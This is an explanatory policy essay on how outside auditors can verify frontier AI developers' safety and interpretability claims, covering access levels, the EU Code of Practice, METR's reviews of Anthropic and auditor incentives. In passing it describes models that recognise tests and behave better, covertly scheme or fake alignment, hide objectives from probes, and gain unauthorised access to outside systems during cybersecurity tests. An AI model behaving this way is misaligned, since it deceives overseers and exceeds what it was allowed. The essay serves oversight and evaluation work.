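In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) ask how little access an auditor needs. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained model's design and the trained model. The same data or procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so they argue that only evidence from the trained model can be firmly attributed to the system under audit. They conclude that every auditor should have at least black-box access.

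Information about training can reveal things that tests of behaviour miss. Cen and Alur describe an objective in Facebook's News Feed that, around 2017, gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts attracting the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the objective in 2017 might have asked about the weighting then.

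The case for black-box access is mostly practical. Such access exposes few trade secrets, works before release, and lets auditors use the same test on models with different designs. Cen and Alur also say that black-box results are guaranteed to be faithful to how an AI system would behave in practice, whereas human recruiters could hide their prejudices if auditors asked them to assess sample applications. That guarantee fails for a model that, like those recruiters, can recognise a test and behave better in it.

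Their argument about attribution applies equally to activations, which also come from the trained model. Cen and Alur accept that black-box audits have blind spots, including the developer's intentions, and that auditors may need more than black-box access. They disagree with Casper and colleagues mainly about how often auditors need it. Outputs alone can't verify a statement like the legislator's "found no evidence", because no number of conversations with the model can confirm what a probe read.

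### The same access as the developer's own testers

In May 2026, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposed that outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. Under this rule, if a developer steers its model to suppress test awareness, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, outside evaluators should be able to do the same. Apollo Research and AVERI also want a minimum level of access regardless of what the developer did: raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, intermediate activations and versions of the model with fewer safeguards.

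In a test of OpenAI's o3, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when researchers removed passages from its reasoning that showed awareness of being evaluated. An outsider who saw only outputs would have measured the 13.2% and couldn't have told how much of the good behaviour depended on o3 thinking it was being tested. With the raw chain of thought, she could have compared the transcripts that mention a test with those that don't. But the scenarios in the two groups might also differ, since an implausible scenario could both prompt a remark about testing and make misbehaviour less likely. Editing the reasoning avoids this problem because the scenario stays the same.

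This shows clearly that outputs are not enough, but it is weaker support for access to activations, which the experiment didn't need. It needed permission to write into the model's reasoning. AL1 lets evaluators view the chain of thought and does not mention editing it, so this fairly modest kind of access is easy to overlook. (Apollo Research also has a stake in the proposal, because deeper access would let it carry out more thorough evaluations.)

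Parity could also give outsiders the developer's blind spots. If the server accepts only the developer's steering vectors, an outsider can confirm the published effect but can't try a better control, such as a vector for general wariness in the case of Mythos Preview. An outsider who can run only the developer's probe will miss whatever that probe misses, so her report of no problems could be no better evidence than one from a tester who saw only outputs.

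### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is meant to help developers of general-purpose AI comply with the EU's AI Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. Two appendices to the code's chapter on safety and security deal with evaluators' access.

Appendix 3.4 covers what evaluation teams need. Apollo Research says adequate access for in-house evaluators includes the chain of thought and, as appropriate, activations, gradients and logits (a model's scores for possible next tokens, before it turns them into probabilities). According to Charnock and colleagues, teams must also receive the system prompt, training data, test sets and past results, where these suit the risk and the method. The appendix says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

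The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.5 as requiring qualified, independent evaluators to assess a model for systemic risk, unless the model is comparably safe to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The developer must give these evaluators adequate access. The Institute's examples are access to the same internals that in-house teams get and to the model versions with the fewest safeguards.

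It's less clear that a developer must let outsiders read activations in any particular case. Charnock and colleagues think "appropriate" access under the Code can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and they treat black-box access as the current minimum. They based this view partly on what companies already do. If regulators did the same, companies that gave outsiders little access would help keep the standard low. Apollo Research and AVERI want official guidance on what state-of-the-art access means under Appendix 3.5.

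The Code's exemption for comparably safe models could matter too. To use it, a developer compares the new model with a reference model. The reference model can be one that was on the market before the Code appeared, if the developer knows enough about it and has no other reasonable grounds for concern. The new model must not score higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, except for negligible differences or minor gains that add no material risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference that would materially increase the risk. A hidden objective might not affect a benchmark score, and a developer that has never looked for one may honestly know of no such difference.

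The Code also expects evaluations to be reproducible. A developer can show this, for example, by having independent third parties reproduce them or by securely giving the EU's AI Office enough of the data, code and documentation. These examples do not mention model weights, which the AI Office would need to rerun a probe.

### What outsiders have been able to do

Practice has lagged behind both the Code and the proposals. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluators had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model, though they had found cases where evaluators were given fine-tuning access or token probabilities. OpenAI and Anthropic had also given British and American government evaluators several versions of their safety filters, along with details of the filters' known weaknesses. These arrangements help outsiders test safeguards, but they don't help them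 check a probe.

Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another case, OpenAI told the evaluation organisation METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Even specialist outsiders therefore had to accept testimony about results they couldn't see.

Apollo Research said that by May 2026 it was working on pre-release tests with all the leading developers. It still described reading the chain of thought as a main way for outsiders to detect test awareness, which they can do only when developers make it available. The o3 project shows that a developer will sometimes allow more access in a joint study. Charnock and colleagues relied on public information, so companies may also have private arrangements that go further. But a legislator who reads that "external experts tested the model" should assume that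 the experts worked from text unless the report states otherwise. Casper and colleagues argue that audit reports should state the access and methods the auditors used, because readers can't interpret the results without them.

### Theft, trade secrets and safeguards

Developers worry that an evaluator, or someone who steals her password, could copy a model or learn how to build a rival. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, rate the risks of different kinds of access. They consulted 39 experts, and Google supported the project. Part of their access–risk matrix looks like this:

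| Access | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. They stress that even black-box access carries risk, since someone can train a copycat model on enough of the original's answers. They also cite Meta's 2023 distribution of LLaMA to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Structured access guards against such leaks because researchers never hold the file.

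The matrix probably overstates the danger of the access an interpretability auditor needs. "Reading internals" covers both downloading the weights and reading activations, and the high rating for theft comes mainly from the weights. "Changing internals" combines permanent changes to the weights with steering, which can end when the run ends. An auditor who steers an isolated copy does not alter the model that customers use.

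Activations can still give away weights. Casper and colleagues warn that an auditor might reconstruct parameters from certain internal numbers, even if the developer never shares the weights. In the simplest case, part of a layer multiplies a list of numbers x by a table of weights W:

y = Wx

If x has d entries and an outsider sees x and y for d suitably different inputs, she can make the x values the columns of one table, X, and the y values the columns of another, Y, and calculate W = YX⁻¹. A server can make this harder by returning activations from only a few points in the network, or by running the outsider's probe for her and returning only the scores.

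Researchers have proposed several safeguards:

- Casper and colleagues describe a system in which auditors write their tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one.
- They also suggest secure rooms at the developer's premises, as nuclear inspectors work on site. Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluation too, but consider it unfeasible for now.
- Hurel and colleagues recommend background checks, logs of each session, passwords that expire automatically and computing environments from which nobody can export data.
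- Contracts can forbid evaluators to disclose trade secrets, as they do in financial auditing.

Charnock and colleagues think measures like these can probably reduce the risks enough, though they will take up the developer's staff time. Some of them also affect how much an outsider's report is worth. The developer can see from session logs which problems the outsider is looking for, and a narrow list of permitted operations can rule out the analysis most likely to find something. A reader would learn a lot from a list of the requests the developer refused.

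### Proving which model the outsider examined

Someone who downloads open weights knows which file she has analysed, but someone working through a developer's server has to trust that the numbers she receives came from the model going on sale. Even without fraud, the two models may differ. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer may change a model significantly during the 20 business days before release, so the evaluators' version may be too different from the one customers get.

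Cryptography offers a partial solution. A hash function H turns a file of weights W into a short code C, and finding a different file with the same code is practically impossible. Before the examination, the developer publishes C. It then uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Here the statement is:

"I know weights W such that H(W) = C, and running the model with W on input x gives y."

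During the examination, y could be the activations that the outsider requested, and after release it could be a reply to a customer. If both proofs use the same C, both results came from the same weights, and the developer has not had to reveal the weights. The developer's rivals or a newspaper's technical staff could check the proofs for the legislator, because checking requires only running a computer program and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about interpretability.

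A proof covers only the results it is about. Suppose a company quietly uses a different model for 1% of replies. If customers pick 100 past replies at random and demand proofs, there is a 63% chance that at least one came from the other model, in which case the company will be unable to provide a proof for it. With 300 replies, the chance is 95%. This check works only if the company cannot predict which replies customers will choose.

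Zero-knowledge proofs also take a lot of computation. Charnock and colleagues think that these proofs and secure enclaves probably need to become more efficient before developers can rely on them at scale. A secure enclave is protected hardware that can run a computation without exposing its contents. It can sign a statement of which program and weights it ran, but the reader then has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

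The hash can show whether two files are identical, but not how similar they are. A tiny correction to the weights changes the hash as completely as retraining would. After an update, the legislator would know that a finding concerned an earlier version, but not whether it still held. The system prompt and safety filters also affect what customers see, and a proof about the weights doesn't cover them unless the developer includes them in the statement.

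A company could prove that a published probe score came from the committed weights, which would rule out an invented number. But a badly trained probe would pass the same check, because the proof confirms that the score was calculated correctly without establishing what it means. The proof also would not reveal a second probe that the company ran on the same weights and left out of its report.

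## What third-party audits add to a report

An outside auditor can see material that a company will never publish, including analyses it left out of a system card. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes the simplest kind of audit, in which the auditor studies this material in confidence and publishes only a conclusion. Suppose a developer claims that no checkpoint (a version of the model saved partway through training) ever pretended to go along with its training in order to protect a goal of its own. The evidence is too sensitive to publish, so outsiders have little reason to believe the claim. Under this proposal, an independent body would review the evidence and report only whether the claim holds up.

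With an audit, the legislator relies on the auditor's word instead of the company's. She may have less to go on than before, because the auditor has promised to keep its reasons secret, so rival experts can't challenge them. The change is still worthwhile if the auditor could have found a mistake and had less reason than the company to hide it.

An auditor might check the company's records to see whether the published statement matches what the company knows privately, or take its own measurements, which could reveal something the company's method missed. In the earlier example, after a clean report, the legislator was only 92.6% confident that a model had no hidden objective, because she wasn't sure whether the company hid bad results. If a trustworthy auditor confirms from the records that the company hid nothing, she should be 95.5% confident. If the auditor instead makes an independent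 measurement and finds nothing, she should be 96.8% confident, and with both checks, 98.1%. Only the measurement requires access to the model's internals.

### What Apollo Research wants to examine

Auditors usually test a model when it is finished or nearly finished. Apollo Research thinks this may be too late to catch scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while hiding intentions or capabilities from the developer. A finished model could escape detection if it misbehaved only when nobody could stop it and researchers understood its reasoning too poorly to predict its behavior in other circumstances. Signs of scheming might be easier to see earlier, before training hides them. Apollo Research says it is very uncertain about this, but that even a plausible risk would justify looking.

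It proposes three kinds of examination:

- In a checkpoint evaluation, the auditor tests versions of the model from different stages of training. The developer can run the tests itself and return the results, or let the auditor question the checkpoints directly.
- In a data inspection, the auditor examines the example answers, practice tasks and scoring systems that the developer used in training.
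- In a process review, the developer documents what went wrong during training and how it responded.

Process reviews could matter a great deal for interpretability, although the proposal doesn't list activations among the things to examine. Apollo Research worries that a developer might notice alarming passages in a model's written reasoning, train the model on nicer-looking reasoning, and repeat this whenever the alarming passages return. After enough rounds, this is hard to distinguish from teaching the model to write reassuring things.

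Suppose a probe detects a hidden objective in a model, and the developer retrains the model until the probe stops detecting it. Each round of retraining has a 30% chance of removing the objective, a 20% chance of hiding it from the probe, and a 50% chance of changing nothing. Once the probe stops detecting the objective, there is a 40% chance that the model still has it. The developer could truthfully write that its probe "found no evidence" of a hidden objective. Readers of the system card would not know about the earlier rounds, but an auditor could see them in the training log.

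Confidentiality limits how much an auditor can explain. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from information that someone could repeat in a few sentences, such as an improvement to an algorithm. A developer can protect bulk data by making auditors work on its own computers and limiting what they can copy. These measures don't protect an algorithm that an auditor can remember, so the developer has to rely on a non-disclosure agreement.

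Apollo Research suggests building trust by starting with old training runs, or with the training data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. The auditor could also write instructions for an AI grader, which the developer runs on its private data and returns the scores. This protects the data well, but the auditor has to take the developer's word for the scores. Apollo Research plans to conduct training-run assessments itself, so it has a stake in the idea.

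### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had deep access but a restricted right to publish when it produced its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). The report is about the speed of AI research, not interpretability, but it offers evidence of what happens when an auditor works under those conditions.

METR carried out the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them data on training, computing power and the performance of unreleased models, along with its own analyses and forecasts. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

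METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Its main evidence was that progress on an index combining scores from many benchmarks had sped up by a factor of 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other versions of the analysis gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

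Deep access led METR to a different figure from the company's own. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that an Anthropic system card had put the acceleration at 1.7, and that METR's figure was higher because it included models the company hadn't released. METR also discounted some of what insiders told it. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because an individual's speed isn't the same as the company's.

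Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR adds that it can't describe some of the redactions clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

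METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR wrote that because of the redactions, the public "must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal", and the legislator is in the same position.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show others how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that METR is worried about. He said that Anthropic was still weighing this trade-off.

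His argument is plausible for research into what speeds up AI progress, but it would be much weaker for most interpretability findings. If an auditor discovered that a company's probe missed 40% of planted objectives, publishing that number would barely help rivals train a better model. Some supporting details, such as the network's design, might still be worth protecting, but the legislator should expect an auditor of interpretability findings to be able to publish error rates, controls and the number of models tested.

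The redactions also limit what other specialists can tell her. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. It suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, but outside criticism would have been especially useful because METR's view changed during the assessment and it warned that it might have missed some.

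Looking at who stood to gain doesn't settle much either. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and rapid progress could attract investors but also alarm regulators. According to METR's *Updates*, METR had recently raised commitments of around $71 million for projects that include tracking recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Evidence of acceleration makes that work look more important. But Mowshowitz says METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which is some reason to think it didn't simply find what it was looking for.

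### Comparing what a company publishes with what it knows

During the same assessment, METR read both the public and the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares them. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private one gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

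Neither version was false, and the numbers are close. But the company had an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research, so its distance from that threshold mattered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

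An auditor could do the same with an interpretability report. Suppose a system card reports that a probe "found no evidence" of test recognition, but an internal document records that the probe had missed several known cases the week before. Someone who had read both would spot the problem without running a probe or looking at activations. This check won't reveal a fault the company missed, but it addresses the legislator's worry that the company left out a worse result, and it needs far less technical access than repeating the analysis.

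Preparing for an audit can also reveal mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by having AI agents search roughly 141,000 transcripts. As the company explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff identified in August while assembling material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

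Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident, and the company found this out because it had to hand the files to somebody else. Nothing in this account suggests that it hid the incident. This is a single, self-reported case, so it can't show how often audits have this effect. But it means that a legislator who counts only the problems auditors find will underestimate what audits achieve.

### A review that relied on the company's report

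Another METR review comes closer to the subject of interpretability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long argument that its models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment. One of its main claims is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that nobody has noticed, is very unlikely. Anthropic supports this claim in four ways:

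- Its experience with earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely in the current ones.
- Its experiments with training processes designed to cause misalignment make it somewhat unlikely.
- The particular training that these models received is somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
- The company's alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Evidence from a model's internals would most naturally be part of the alignment assessment, as it was for Mythos Preview. Anthropic lists limitations of the argument, including the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes.

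Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October. They describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't rerun a probe, check a verbalizer's readings or look for a result that Anthropic hadn't written down. Any evidence from activations reached them as Anthropic's testimony, as it would the legislator. According to a heading in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

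A skilled reader can still find faults in a written argument. Suppose each of Anthropic's four reasons would, on its own, halve the odds that a model has this kind of misalignment. If the reasons are independent, together they cut the odds by a factor of 16. If they all depend on the assumption that tests would detect a misaligned model, together they could do little more than halve the odds. A reviewer could notice that dependence from the text alone, but couldn't tell that a probe had been trained on poor examples unless Anthropic had described them.

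METR's agreement with Anthropic carries some weight because METR has disagreed before. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the company's February report, METR wrote "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion", but still agreed that the risk was low. An auditor that accepts a conclusion but rejects the argument for it is doing more than repeating the company's claims, so it passes Goldman's test better than a loyal follower would. However, METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold the non-public evidence in that case.

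In METR's list of updates, which runs from 2023 to November 2026, no publication is described as an audit of an interpretability finding. For now, the legislator can learn from METR's work how far to trust an auditor with this kind of access, but not whether a company's probes work.

### Who controls publication

Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they made minor changes in response to its comments but changed none of their conclusions. This is reassuring about the review that was published, but nobody outside can tell how many reviews a company has vetoed.

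Auditors could reduce this problem by announcing each engagement before it starts. Suppose the legislator knows that an auditor is looking for a hidden objective, that the company will veto any unfavourable report, and that nothing else could stop publication. If no report appears, she should raise her estimate of a hidden objective from 10% to 57%, as she would after reading an alarm. In practice, delays or a lack of staff can also prevent publication, so she should raise her estimate by less.

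A pilot project earlier in 2026 gave companies more protection than this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the risks from AI agents they used internally, published as METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Companies could leave silently, METR set a high bar for contesting redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. These terms may have persuaded the four competitors to take part, but they also make it hard to interpret the absence of a company or a criticism.

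Some redactions matter very little. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had removed from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He wrote that the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought OpenAI's review was reasonable for a public document that METR did not intend as a robust form of formal oversight.

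| METR publication | Control that the company had | What METR says about the result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 evaluation, 2025 | Review before publication | The redactions did not affect conclusions or tone |
| Frontier Risk Report, 2026 | Redaction, with an option to leave silently | Nothing else important was missing, except where noted |
| Misalignment review, 20 October 2026 | Veto and redaction | Anthropic redacted nothing |
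| Acceleration assessment, 5 November 2026 | Redaction of non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the most informative evidence |

The November assessment has the most redacted evidence of the four, but its terms may be better for the legislator than those of the October review. A company that can veto a report can hide an unfavourable conclusion, which it can't do if it can remove only the evidence. The legislator couldn't have judged most of that evidence herself, but she loses the chance that another specialist would read it and tell her that METR had made a mistake.

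Both leading developers have since promised deeper access. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and named METR as a suitable choice. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he supported independent evaluators with access like an employee's. Anthropic later described its plans in *An update on independent evaluators*. Jurkovic and colleagues began their review before that announcement and did not have the access it describes. They expect different terms in future. McCandlish says the acceleration assessment was also separate from this programme. By 19 November, Mowshowitz referred in *AI #195* to OpenAI's "new somewhat embedded evaluators".

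Short placements inside AI companies have already uncovered new vulnerabilities. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. In October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same with OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned behaviour. Insiders are well placed to report findings like these, because the company can reproduce an attack and fix the weakness without taking anyone's word for it.

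An evaluator with the same access as an employee may still be unable to read a model's activations, since many employees probably can't either. Even an evaluator who can examine everything may be allowed to publish very little. When a company announces that it has embedded evaluators, the legislator therefore needs to ask what technical access they have and what they have the right to publish.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

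The best evidence that incentives change what auditors report comes from an experiment on factory pollution audits in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state required certain factories to submit pollution audits every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported high pollution therefore risked losing the customer.

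The researchers worked with the state regulator to randomly select 233 of 473 factories for a different two-year system, while the rest kept the old one. Under the new system, they randomly assigned auditors to factories and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff remeasured a random sample of the same pollution sources. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

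Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Even if every violation the auditors reported was real, about 56% of the factories they declared compliant were breaking the limit. A clean audit should have lowered a reader's estimate of the chance that a factory was breaking the limit only from 59% to 56%.

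Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers assigned factories to the new system at random, so the reforms are by far the most likely cause of these differences. The experiment can't show exactly how much each reform contributed, because the researchers introduced most of them together.

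Audits of AI companies in 2026 have adopted some of these remedies and not others:

| Remedy in Gujarat | METR's assessment of Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | Anthropic invited METR |
| Fixed payment from a central pool | METR took no payment and relies on donations, but received free tokens |
| Independent repeat measurements | The redactions prevent outsiders from repeating most of the analysis |
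| Extra pay for accuracy | None, though METR has a reputation to protect |

Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest. METR accepts no compensation for risk assessments, according to its *Featured Research* page, though companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. Access can also create a conflict, because METR can't do this research without it and a company that dislikes a report can decline to invite METR back. METR has published unwelcome findings about Anthropic more than once and has kept its access, so the pressure can't be overwhelming. A newer auditor with one cooperative developer and no other funding might find it harder to resist.

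Repeat measurements would probably help the most with interpretability. If a second body re-examined one audit in five, chosen at random, an auditor who cut corners on five audits would face a 67% chance of having at least one of them re-examined. The developer would have to preserve the exact model, prompts, activations and probes, but it could keep them on its own servers. The second body should also be free to use different tools.

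Assigning auditors at random would be harder. Few organisations have the skills to audit a leading model, and developers want to know who will see their secrets. They have some reason to be careful, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. A regulator could still keep a short list of auditors who meet a security standard and choose from it at random.

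The comparison with Gujarat is limited because those auditors measured a known quantity with established instruments, and many of them apparently knew that their reports were wrong. An honest, well-paid and independent interpretability auditor can still miss a hidden objective because nobody has a sufficiently sensitive method. Better incentives can stop auditors from concealing what they find, but they improve the methods only slowly, by rewarding people who develop better ones.

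### What an audit requirement would have to specify

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. "Internal controls" here refers to a company's own procedures for managing risk, not to a model's internals. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

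An external auditor could read a company's documents and interview its staff without ever examining the model's activations. A bill meant to make interpretability findings easier to trust would therefore have to do more than require an audit. It would have to specify whether the auditor may run its own probes, who chooses and pays the auditor, and whether the company can stop the auditor from publishing a conclusion. It could also require the auditor to state which findings depend on redacted evidence, as METR did in November. Readers would then know how much they are taking on trust, and the company would not have to reveal any secrets.
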